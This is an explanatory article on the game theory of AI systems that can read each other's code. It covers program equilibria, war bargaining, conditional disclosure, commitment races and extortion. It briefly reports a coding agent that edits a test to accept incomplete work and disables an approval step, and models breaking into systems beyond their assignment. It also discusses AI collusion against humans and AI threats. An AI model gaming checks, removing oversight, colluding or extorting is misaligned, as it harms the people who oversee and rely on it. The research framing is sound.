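# Strategic consequences of mutual inspectability between advanced AI systems

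## What it means for AI systems to inspect one another

Two or more AI systems are mutually inspectable when each can examine the others' inner workings well enough to predict the behaviour that matters between them. Most of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, assumes that players cannot inspect each other's thinking. This is a reasonable assumption for people, firms and governments, but it may not hold for software, because one program can read another's code. Theorists have asked since the 1980s how players would behave if they could read each other. The question has become more practical now that AI agents, which take actions for users instead of only answering questions, have begun to deal with one another.

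AI agents can currently check each other's identity, but they can't tell how the other will decide. A2A (Agent-to-Agent) is a common standard that lets agents from different vendors find each other, exchange messages and hand over tasks. More than 150 organisations supported it by April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). An agent using A2A can prove its identity with a cryptographically signed card, and it can work with other agents without sharing its internal memory.

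### What there is to inspect

A present-day agent consists of a model and the software around it, called the harness. The model is a neural network, and what it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. On its own, a language model only produces text. The harness turns it into an agent by feeding it information and carrying out its decisions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight components, including the memory that persists between sessions, the tools the agent can use, its standing instructions, and the permissions that determine which actions need a person's approval. Much of this is ordinary code or plain English that a competent reader can follow. The weights are harder to understand. Anyone with a copy can run the model, but they cannot tell what it will do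 just by reading the numbers.

Even a perfect reading of an AI system's weights would leave out much of what determines its behaviour. Gertler and colleagues cite a programming benchmark on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, though the comparison covers only 50 tasks and measures skill. They also cite a case that bears more directly on conduct. In preliminary tests during 2026, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into computer systems outside their assignment could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran in the company's production harness, with its usual instructions, rather than in the research set-up. This result comes from one evaluation, but it suggests that a rival inspecting only the weights would have missed most of what determined how dangerous such an agent was.

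Memory alone can change what an agent does. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested six models in 3,000 trials with questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, using fixed search results so that every agent had the same sources to choose from. A short stored note that the user preferred a particular publisher raised the chance of that publisher appearing among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. Hagar points out that commercial products often give no full view of their memory systems, so memory is also one of the parts of an agent that an outsider is least likely to see.

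An agent can also change after an inspection. Coding agents now write parts of their own harness. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that first edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then gives a new tool permission to write files, and finally turns off the approval step for that tool. None of these edits need look alarming on its own. Inspection results therefore apply to an agent at one moment, and their value depends on how long they stay accurate.

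### Full, partial, one-sided and mutual inspection

Inspection varies in depth and in direction. Under full inspection, an agent receives the other's exact program. Partial inspection narrows down what the other system might be without identifying it exactly. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this difference with a model in which each program receives a list of the programs its opponent might be, with a probability attached to each. Inspection is full if the list always contains only the true program, absent if the list stays the same whatever the opponent submits, and partial in all other cases.

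Most realistic cases fall between full access and no access. One agent may be able to send another test questions without seeing its weights, or may know only that both were built from the same base model. The information can be very limited. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each agent sees only a single number that measures how similar the two are. Inspection can also be unreliable. Some theorists study "translucent" players, who choose a strategy knowing that others may detect a last-minute change. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) treats this as inspection that doesn't reduce the inspector's payoff but sometimes fails.

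Inspection is one-sided when one party can read the other but cannot itself be read. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) illustrates this with a customer, Alice, who has $100,000 in savings, and a company, Bobble, that offers an AI to manage them. If the AI behaves honestly, Alice and Bobble share a profit of $50,000. If Bobble has told it to steal, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Alice expects theft, so she keeps her money in the bank. Bobble then shares part of the AI's source code, which lets Alice pay $7,000 to run the AI in a sealed test and learn what it will do. The AI cannot tell the test from real use, or at least cannot act on the difference.

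This does not produce complete honesty. If Alice always tested, Bobble would never cheat, and the $7,000 test would be a waste. In the good equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone), Alice tests five times in six and otherwise trusts Bobble without testing, while Bobble cheats 7% of the time. On average, Alice comes out $16,250 ahead and Bobble $25,000. The bad equilibrium, in which Alice walks away without testing, still exists. One-sided inspection also does not always help both parties. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, it benefits only the inspecting party. They also construct games in which it benefits only the party under inspection, and others in which it harms both because their cooperation depended on privacy.

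Inspection is mutual when each side can read the other. The two readings need not be equally deep.

### A game between programs that read each other

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard model of two parties who would both gain from cooperating and nevertheless fail to. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, tells it as a story about two programmers, each of whom decides whether to open some private disk space to public use. Each would like the other's space and would prefer to keep their own. With the payoffs that Duclaux and colleagues use, and with player 1's result first in each cell, the game looks like this:

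| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the players meet once and cannot inspect each other. If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defection is better in both cases, so game theorists say it dominates. The same holds for player 2. Both therefore defect and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. Promising beforehand to cooperate doesn't help, because a player who promises still does better by breaking the promise.

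In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then acts on the player's behalf. A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs from which no player can gain by changing only their own program. Tennenholtz took the underlying idea from John von Neumann, who observed in the 1940s that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that it or any other program can read. This makes it possible to write a program that cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Later writers call this program CliqueBot.

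When both players submit CliqueBot, the two files match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2. Player 1 could get 3 only by defecting while player 2's program cooperates. But to defect, player 1 must submit a different program, so the files no longer match and player 2's CliqueBot defects. Player 1 then gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating, both worse than 2. The payoffs are the same as in the original game, but neither player can now switch to defecting without making the other's program defect too.

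Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If both players submit programs that defect whatever they read, neither can gain by switching, because no program can earn more than 0 against constant defection and both players already get 0. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any stable pair of actions in the original game remains stable when the players submit the corresponding programs. Letting programs read each other therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. A mixed pair, with CliqueBot on one side and constant defection on the other, is not stable, because the defecting player could move from 0 to 2 by switching to CliqueBot, though it would need to know exactly which CliqueBot to copy.

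Other equilibria lie between the good one and the bad one, and some are unfair. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can sustain any result, from whatever mix of actions, that gives each player at least what that player could secure against hostile opponents. In this game that minimum is 0. If player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates with probability 1/2, player 1 averages 0.5 and player 2 averages 2.5. Both averages are above 0, so two programs that punish any departure with defection can sustain this arrangement. Mutual reading therefore does not determine which of many stable bargains the players will reach.

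CliqueBot shows that programs can cooperate by reading each other's code, but it is a poor design. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that if two communities write slightly different versions of it, the versions will defect on each other. Even an extra space in the code is enough to cause this. More robust programs respond to what the other program would do, which they determine by mathematical proof or by running its code.

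Language models can already predict how some programs will behave by reading their source code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave a range of models the source code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Strategies that involved chance were harder to predict. Newer models are much more capable than these 2025 models, but the test used programs that people wrote in ordinary Python. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner contrast such code with neural weights, which they call opaque.

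### Conditional commitment, and why software may allow it

CliqueBot is the simplest example of a conditional commitment, a binding policy whose action depends on what the other party has bound itself to do. As Tennenholtz remarks, it gives an exact meaning to the sentence "I will cooperate if you will cooperate". If two people both say this, each is waiting for the other, and either can go back on it later. In the program game, comparing the two files always gives an answer, and neither player can rewrite a program after the reading has begun. A conditional commitment also differs from ordinary reciprocity, which responds to what the other party did last time. CliqueBot responds to the other party's policy before anyone has acted, so it works between parties who will meet only once.

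The definition does not require good will. A program also counts as a conditional commitment if it reads its opponent's code and does harm unless that code is certain to yield.

The argument also assumes that the program being inspected is the one that acts. The Effective Altruism Foundation, a nonprofit, illustrates this in its research agenda on conflict between AI systems with an example of two robots that play the game by pressing buttons. Reading a robot's source code does not guarantee that its finger will follow the program's output. One proposed way to partly address this problem is attestation, in which hardware provides signed evidence of which software is loaded on a machine.

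People and states have never been able to inspect one another in this way. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, observes that people can only partly judge others' intentions from their speech, faces and gestures, so they make their promises credible through contracts, treaties and audits, which cost more. A state can let inspectors count its missiles, but it cannot show them what its leaders would do in a crisis. Software might differ because its decision procedure can be examined directly. As *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) points out, one can run several copies of an AI, erase its memory or read its source code. None of this is possible with a human leader. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, offer the nearest human parallel when they compare programs that read each other to companies that read each other's bylaws. The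 parallel is imperfect because people have discretion in applying bylaws, whereas a program's text and inputs determine what it does. However, the Effective Altruism Foundation notes that AI systems lack signals that evolution gave humans, such as anger that is hard to fake, so two AI systems that could not read each other might trust each other less than two people would.

Some writers conclude that mutual inspection would prevent wars between AI systems, because it would remove the two standard reasons why rational parties fight: private information about their strength or resolve, and the inability to bind themselves to a settlement. Others expect it to strengthen threats, since a target that can verify a threat can no longer dismiss it as a bluff. Levine, among others, warns that AI systems able to trust one another could collude against the humans they work for, who could not detect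 such agreements or make comparable ones. Sceptics expect very little to change. They argue that it may be impossible to establish what a large neural network will do, or to confirm that the network being inspected is the one making the decisions.

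## The case that inspection would prevent war between AI systems

The argument that mutual inspection would bring peace starts from a puzzle about wars between states. War destroys things that both sides want, so two rational opponents should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) identifies private information and commitment problems as the two main reasons they sometimes fail to, and inspection is meant to remove both. In a commitment problem, a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it.

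### The deals that beat a war

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100 to each. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize, and each side loses 10 by fighting. A wins with probability 0.6, so A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30. These sum to 80, which is 20 less than the prize is worth, so any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off.

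In general, if p is A's chance of winning and the damage war would do to each side is measured as a fraction of the prize, A's share can be anywhere from p minus the damage to A to p plus the damage to B. The width of this range is the total damage, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

Fearon needs three assumptions to show that such a range always exists. There must be a true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither side can be risk-seeking, so each must like a sure 50 at least as much as a coin toss for 100. And the prize must be divisible. If these hold, the common explanation that each side went to war because it expected a net gain explains very little, because A does expect to gain from fighting here but would gain more from a settlement that gave it 60.

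### When one side cannot show its strength

Now suppose B is either weak or strong, and A cannot tell which. A would beat a weak B with probability 0.8 and a strong B with probability 0.4. War still reduces each side's payoff by 10, so a weak B has an expected payoff of 10 from war and a strong B has 50. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or goes to war.

| A's offer to B | If B is weak | If B is strong |
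|---|---|---|
| 10 | B accepts: A gets 90, B gets 10 | War: A expects 30, B expects 50 |
| 50 | B accepts: each gets 50 | B accepts: each gets 50 |

If A thinks B is strong with probability q, the low offer earns A an average of 90 − 60q, which is more than the safe 50 whenever q is below 2/3. A then makes the low offer, and war follows if B is in fact strong, even though neither side has made a mistake. At even odds, A accepts a 50% risk of war to raise its average from 50 to 60. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives the general threshold as the gap between B's two chances of winning, divided by that gap plus both sides' costs, which here is 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. Higher costs lower the threshold and make A more cautious.

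A learns nothing if B says it is strong, because a weak B would say the same to get 50 instead of 10. Fearon proves for a model of this kind that such announcements change neither A's demand nor the risk of war, at least when A does not choose its demands at random. A signal is informative only if a weaker state would hesitate to send it. Mobilising troops is such a signal, largely because it makes war more likely.

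Two of Fearon's historical cases illustrate the problem, one involving willingness to fight and the other military strength. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. Ten years earlier, Russian leaders had been almost sure that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan of attack. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and explaining the plan would have helped Russia defeat it.

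If A could read B, and B could not fake what A read, A would offer 10 to a weak B and 50 to a strong one, and either would accept. Inspection might be especially useful for judging resolve, the amount of loss a party will bear before it yields, because in an AI system resolve may be a property of the decision procedure. Strength is harder to read from code alone, because it also depends on hardware, weapons and allies. Inspection could also help when the two sides have the same facts but disagree about who would win. Fearon attributes such disagreements to the limits of human reasoning about something as complicated as a war. Two AI systems that could examine each other's estimates might find where those estimates diverge.

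In this model, avoiding war with a strong B raises A's payoff from 30 to 50, while B gets 50 either way. If q had been above 2/3, a weak B would have received the generous offer of 50 without inspection, but only 10 with it. Whether an agent in B's position would agree to inspection is a separate question.

### When one side cannot bind itself

The second cause of war can operate even when the parties know everything about each other. Suppose there are two rounds, each with a prize of 100, and a war in the first round decides who gets both prizes. A would win a war in the first round with probability 0.7, but B is growing stronger, and A's chance will fall to 0.1 by the second round. Fighting reduces each side's payoff by 10, as before.

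If A attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If it keeps the peace, B can give it the whole first prize. But in the second round B could expect 90 − 10 = 80 from a war, so it will never leave A more than 20. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to A, and A attacks. B then expects only 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50. Both would do better if B gave A the first prize and 40 of the second, which would leave A with 140 and B with 60. Any amount between 30 and 50 from the second prize would also leave both better off. But once B has grown strong, it will have no reason to give A more than 20, and A knows this in advance.

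A attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if B would never have attacked. Fearon also analyses a dispute with endless rounds. Let p₁ be the rising side's chance of winning now, p₂ its chance from the next round onwards, and c the declining side's cost of war as a fraction of one round's prize. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight each side gives to the next round compared with this one. The declining side attacks if δp₂ − p₁ is greater than c(1 − δ)². If δ is 0.9, c(1 − δ)² is only a hundredth of c, so a moderate cost of war does little to deter a patient side that expects a large loss of power.

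A large advantage from striking first creates a similar problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. If A's chance of winning in the first example is 0.75 when it attacks first and 0.45 when B does, A must get at least 65 to refrain from attacking, and B must get at least 45. No division of 100 satisfies both. Fearon doubts that this happens often between states. Smaller advantages are more common, and they narrow the range of workable deals. With chances of 0.65 and 0.55, A's share would have to lie between 55 and 65 instead of 50 and 70.

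Sometimes the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because the Finns feared that Stalin would use the advantage to press for more. Computing hardware could cause the same problem between AI systems, since whichever system received it in a settlement would become stronger and could then demand more.

Fearon considers a third possible cause, a prize that cannot be divided, and finds it less convincing because the parties could use side payments, take turns or draw lots. He cites Mafia families that used lotteries to share out construction contracts. In the first example, a lottery that gave A the whole prize with probability 0.6 would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is better for both than war. But if A lost the draw, it would have an incentive to fight, since it would otherwise get nothing and could still expect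 50 from war. A lottery therefore works only if both sides can bind themselves to accept the result, which makes an indivisible prize look like another commitment problem.

Inspection alone does not solve any of these problems. A attacks because it already knows what B will do in the second round. B needs a way to bind its later self that A can verify. Conditional commitments might provide this. B would run a program that gives A 40 in the second round, and A would read the program before deciding whether to attack. The deal would hold as long as B could not replace the program before then. Similarly, each side could run a program that refrains from striking first if the other side's program does too, or one that accepts the result of a lottery.

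States have few ways to make a promise of restraint credible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they would not start a preventive war. A promise backed by a penalty is credible only if the penalty is larger than the gain from breaking the promise, and the gain from overwhelming superiority could be enormous. Governments also change leaders and aims, so sincere intentions today may not last. Patell and Guest think restraint is hard to make credible if American dominance is certain, and more feasible if rivals are unsure it is coming. They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it very difficult or impossible to threaten a rival's survival later. An AI system that could permanently fix part of its own decision procedure would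 have something close to a foreclosure guarantee. Present systems are far from this, since coding agents can already rewrite parts of the software that runs them.

The prospects for peace look worse when only one side is an AI. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to conflict between AI systems and humans and concludes that war would be comparatively likely. Humans struggle to measure what AI systems can do or to interpret how they work, and the systems' power could grow in sudden jumps. Goldstein adds that the two sides might lack the common reference points, such as cities and borders, that help human enemies agree on limits to a war. Two AI systems could face equally sudden shifts in power, but if they could inspect each other and make binding commitments, they would have a remedy that humans facing an AI do not.

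### Revealing information only on conditions

Allowing inspection can be dangerous, as Japan's war plans show. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) propose avoiding this danger through conditional disclosure, in which a party reveals its private information only to another party that has committed to using it in an agreed way.

They illustrate the idea with a country that has a weak point. Suppose that B from the earlier example, whose army may be weak or strong, also has a weak point in one of two places, which A considers equally likely. With illustrative numbers, A gains 5 and B loses 15 if A strikes the right place, and A loses 8 if it strikes the wrong one. A will not strike without knowing which place is right. But if B lets inspectors in to assess its army, they will also discover the weak point.

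Suppose B is strong and A is about to make its low offer. If B lets the inspectors in, A will raise the offer to 50 and then strike the weak point, leaving B with 35. If B keeps them out, it will reject the low offer and fight, and can expect 50. B therefore prefers war, even though inspection would have prevented it.

The difficulty arises because B cannot show its army without also revealing its weak point. If B had no weak point, or could hide it while showing its army, a strong B would prove its strength, and A would read a refusal as a sign of weakness. Neural networks may have the same problem. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that a network without cleanly separated modules might have to expose exploitable information to reveal anything else about itself.

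Conditional disclosure makes a deal possible. B's program lets the inspectors in only if A's program will certainly give a strong B 60 and leave the weak point alone. B then gets 60 instead of 50, and A gets 40 instead of 30.

The theorem extends this to any number of players and to private information of many kinds. Before the game begins, each player learns its own private information, which game theorists call its type. It then submits a device, a rule that reads the other players' devices and decides both what to disclose and how to act. The devices serve a target plan, which specifies what everyone will do for every combination of types. Each device follows these rules:

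- Disclose this player's type to every player who has submitted the agreed device, and to nobody else.
- If all the others have submitted the agreed devices, carry out this player's part of the target plan.
- Otherwise, punish.

If a single player deviates from the agreement, the others punish it by jointly taking whatever action holds it to the lowest payoff they can enforce. They pool their information but keep it from the deviator, who could otherwise use it to reduce the loss. They do not need to know the deviator's type.

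DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain any set of payoffs that meets two conditions. The payoffs must be feasible, meaning that some plan, possibly one that uses chance, produces them. They must also be "interim individually rational", meaning that every player, whatever its type, expects at least as much from the plan as from its best response to the punishment. For player j this condition reads

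x(t) ≥ max over a of E[u(t, a, τ)],

where t is player j's type, x(t) is its expected payoff from the plan, a is any action it might take instead, u is its payoff and τ is the punishment by the other players. The average, E, runs over the types that the others might have, because player j does not know them. DiGiovanni and Clifton also prove the converse: no equilibrium of the game produces payoffs outside this set.

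The proof of the main result works through the rules of the device. If all players submit the agreed device, they learn one another's types, so they have the information they need to carry out the plan. If one player submits something else, the others still share their types with each other, which is enough to carry out the punishment. The deviator then gets at most the right-hand side of the inequality. By the second condition, this is no more than the plan would have given it, so it gains nothing by deviating.

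Unlike earlier theorems, this one does not require the agreement to be incentive compatible. An agreement is incentive compatible if no player would gain by pretending to have a different type. The economist Françoise Forges showed in 2013 what players can achieve with conditional commitments when they cannot verify each other's types, and her result requires this condition. Suppose the plan gives B a share equal to its chance of winning a war, so that a strong B gets 60 and a weak B gets 20. This is not incentive compatible, because a weak B would gain 40 by passing for strong. If A had to rely on B's word, the agreement would collapse. But in DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, players can withhold their type and cannot fake it, so a weak B cannot claim the 60. It can prove that it is weak and receive 20, or refuse and face a war worth 10 to it.

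Dropping this condition matters because in some bargaining problems no incentive-compatible agreement is fully efficient, so players who cannot verify each other's claims must waste something. DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example that resembles an arms race. Two firms bid for a prize, the higher bidder wins, and both must pay their bids. Each firm's valuation of the prize is private and equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, neither firm reveals its valuation, and each bids half the square of that valuation. A firm that values the prize at 0.8 bids 0.32 and expects a profit of 0.32. With conditional disclosure, both firms could reveal their valuations, and the firm with the lower valuation could bid nothing while the other bid a tiny amount. The same firm would then win with probability 0.8 and expect a profit of almost 0.64.

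### From devices to programs

The devices in the theorem have the same defect as CliqueBot, because they recognise only the exact devices in the agreed set. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also built a program that evaluates other programs by what they do. Before disclosing anything, this program usually runs the other player's program to check whether that program would disclose in return and keep to the plan.

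The other program may be running the first one for the same reason, and the two could simulate each other forever. To prevent this, each program has a small probability, ε, of disclosing and cooperating without a full check. A shared random signal makes copies of the program do so together, which ends the chain of simulations. The programs cannot tell how deep in the chain they are, so they cannot choose to cooperate in a simulation and cheat in the real game.

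This flexibility lets a player gain a little by cheating. The most a player can gain by switching programs is the highest payoff in the game multiplied by ((1 − ε)⁻² − 1). If ε is 1% and the highest payoff is 100, the gain is at most about 2.

### What the theorem assumes

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, agreements can hold without a court, mediator or world government to enforce them, but the players must meet demanding conditions. Each device must control what its owner does, and the other players must be able to read it. Disclosed information must be true. All players must start with the same beliefs about which types are likely, agree on the plan, and trust a common source of randomness if the plan involves chance. The proof covers only one player cheating alone, not two players switching devices together.

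DiGiovanni and Clifton call their framework an idealised standard that neither human institutions nor AI systems currently meet. They point out that sharing code may reveal private information before the other side has committed to anything, in addition to the familiar problem of showing that the shared code is the code that runs. One possible way to protect private information is a modular design, in which an agent can expose the part that makes its commitments and keep the information in another part. Another is a sealed box. Each agent places a copy of itself inside, the copies read one another in full, and only the resulting decisions come out. If a copy tries to send out information that another agent has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

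The agents would also need to understand each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that different agents may implement commitments in incompatible ways. DiGiovanni and Clifton raise a similar concern about neural networks, where a commitment may be implicit in the weights. Networks that different developers trained independently might not recognise each other's commitments unless the developers had coordinated beforehand. The theorem is best understood as an upper limit on what inspection could achieve.

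### Conflicts that inspection would not prevent

Some AI systems might want to fight. Fearon's range of deals exists because both sides would rather avoid the costs of war, and training might not produce that preference. In the first example, if both systems were spiteful and each valued a loss of 1 to the other as much as a gain of 2 to itself, A would need at least 63.3 to prefer peace and B would need at least 43.3. These add up to more than 100, so no settlement would satisfy both. Systems that enjoyed risk might also find no acceptable settlement, since each might prefer a gamble for everything to a safe share. In either case, inspection would only confirm that no settlement would satisfy both. To prevent such wars, developers would have to avoid creating these preferences.

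Computation also limits what agents can learn from inspection. Predicting what a complicated program will do can take as much work as running it, and no general method can predict the behaviour of every possible program. Prediction is harder when the inspected program's behaviour depends on its own prediction of what the inspector will do. Agents could make prediction easier by using simple commitment procedures that others can check, but they would have to build these in and give up some freedom to act outside them.

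AI systems may become capable of fighting one another before they can make themselves inspectable. In a fast race, a developer that stops to add inspection could fall behind one that does not. Developers might also settle early on designs that can never support credible commitments. Their systems could then fight a war that none of the humans in charge would approve of on reflection, even if each system was trying to do what its developer wanted.

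The last limit applies even to rational systems that want peace and have all the technology the theorem assumes. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents* classifies the ways rational agents can reach an outcome that is worse for everyone. Conditional commitment deals with the inability to make binding promises, and conditional disclosure deals with private information. Neither solves miscoordination, in which each agent does what is best given its beliefs about the other, but those beliefs are wrong and their strategies are incompatible. Communication should usually fix the simplest form, in which both want the same outcome but fail to find it, like two people who plan to meet in New York without naming a place. The harder form is a bargaining problem, in which each side prefers a different deal.

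The example of the weak and strong B has this problem. If the probability that B is strong is 1/4, A would average 75 by gambling on the low offer, but only 70 under the plan that gives a strong B 60 and a weak B 20. A would prefer a plan that gave a strong B 60 and a weak B 10, because it would then average 77.5. Both plans are peaceful, and the theorem can sustain either. But if A submits a device for one plan and B submits a device for the other, neither device recognises the other as the agreed one, so both carry out the punishment, which in this case is war. The two systems could read each other perfectly and still fight, because they had bound themselves to incompatible demands before settling on a plan.

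## The case that inspection would strengthen threats

If AI systems could make their promises credible by letting others read their code, they could make their threats credible in the same way. Verifying that a program will carry out a threat is as easy as verifying that it will keep a promise. The main worry is extortion, which means gaining a concession by threatening a harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to cause.

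### Why readability rewards firmness

Suppose A demands 40 from B and threatens to do 50 in damage if B refuses. A would lose 5 by carrying out the threat and would gain nothing.

If A can read B's code, it can find out in advance whether a threat would work. If B gives in whenever it would lose less by doing so, it will hand over 40 to avoid losing 50, so A threatens it. If B never gives in, A has nothing to gain from a threat and could lose 5, so it leaves B alone. B therefore ends up 40 better off with the rule that looks reckless than with the one that looks sensible.

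A has a difficulty of its own. Once B has refused, A has no reason to spend 5 on punishing it, so B may suspect a bluff. A target that weighs costs will pay only if it thinks A is more than 80% likely to go through with the threat, since 80% of 50 is 40. But if B can read A's code, and the code carries out the threat after any refusal, B has no room for doubt. The results are as follows, with A's first in each cell:

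| | B pays when paying is cheaper | B never pays |
|---|---|---|
| A makes no threat | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A always carries out its threat | 40, −40 | −5, −50 |

Either side can therefore gain by committing to a firm policy that the other can read, and the outcome depends on who commits first. If B is already running a program that never pays, A does best by making no threat. If A has already committed to punishing refusal, B does best by paying. If both commit before either has read the other, they end up in the bottom right cell, the worst result for both.

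Either side might still take that risk. If A has to choose without seeing B's code, binding itself is worthwhile as long as the chance that B never pays is below 8/9, because A gains eight times as much from a success as it loses from a failure. If A has not yet bound itself, it will read B's code and threaten B only if B would pay. B therefore does better to rule out paying unless it thinks A is more than 80% likely to have bound itself already.

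### Commitment races

In a commitment race, each party hurries to bind itself before the others do, so that they must adapt. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that AI systems could fall into such races if they choose actions purely by their expected consequences. Such a system will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will itself give in to any threat it believes. The classic example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same.

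Which system commits first depends more on what each one knows than on when it acts. A system that binds itself before learning about its rival cannot be swayed by what the rival has done, so each has an incentive to commit while still ignorant. Kokotajlo points out that AI systems would collectively benefit from learning more about the world and each other before committing, but that each gains individually by committing early. They might therefore make their most important commitments when they are least able to judge them.

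The race could produce a war even between systems that only want to defend themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two systems that commit to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of computing power, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two-thirds of each side's maximum. If A has committed to fight for 67 and B to fight for 50, they will go to war over 17 units, because by each side's definition the other is bullying it.

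People seldom carry out devastating threats, but Kokotajlo gives reasons to doubt that AI systems would be equally restrained. A program can acquire a lifelong vendetta through a change to its code, which a person can hardly do by choice. Others would also find the program's vendetta easier to verify. Some AI systems might be harder to retaliate against than people are, and might care less about their reputation. These arguments concern systems that do not yet exist, and Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is a big one.

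In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between AI systems, published DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a plan of work on such failures. It gives a simple example of incompatible demands, which are binding demands that add up to more than there is to divide. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both lock in the demand during this delay, so their demands already total 120% of the resource by the time they can read each other.

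Each system could instead promise to drop its demand if the other had made an incompatible one. But a rival that read this promise could safely demand more, because it would know the first system would back down. Each might therefore prefer a demand it cannot retract. DiGiovanni notes that being able to make conditional commitments does not by itself remove the incentive to make unconditional ones.

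### Why a little credibility may be worse than none

The delay in the 60% case suggests that inspection could do the most harm while it is still unreliable. In a variant of the extortion example, B pays when it would lose less by paying than by refusing. A can bind itself to its threat, but B verifies this in time only with probability v. If B verifies it, B pays 40. If not, B refuses because it assumes that A is bluffing, which any system can do without losing anything. A's program then carries out the threat, and B loses 50 and A loses 5, for a total loss of 55.

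If A binds itself, it gains 40v − 5(1 − v) on average, which is positive when v is above 1/9. The average damage is 55(1 − v).

| Chance that B verifies in time | A's average gain from binding itself | Does A bind itself? | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −5 | No | 0 |
| 10% | −0.5 | No | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | Yes | 44 |
| 50% | 17.5 | Yes | 27.5 |
| 90% | 35.5 | Yes | 5.5 |
| 100% | 40 | Yes | 0 |

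Raising v from 10% to 20% increases the damage from 0 to 44, because A begins to make threats that B usually fails to recognise as real. Further increases in v reduce the damage. At 100% nothing is destroyed, but B still pays 40 every time.

The exact figures depend on the example. If carrying out the threat reduced A's payoff by 40 instead of 5, A would not bind itself until v passed 50%. The pattern will appear wherever a threat becomes worth making before it becomes reliably believable. AI systems might go through a period when this is true, since early inspection methods are likely to be slow and fallible.

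### Refusing, always or sometimes

The table of payoffs suggests that a target can defend itself by never paying. This works against a threatener that reads the target's code before committing itself, but fails against one that has already committed. A target could also refuse to read the threatener's code, like a driver in Chicken who puts on a blindfold, so that the threatener gains nothing by committing visibly. But this is also a way of committing first, and if both drivers do it, they can still crash.

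A target that refuses threats also has to recognise them. A commenter on Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* gives the example of a lender who will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage. The lender is protecting its own interests and would repossess the house even if doing so could not influence anyone, so the owner would be mistaken to ignore the warning.

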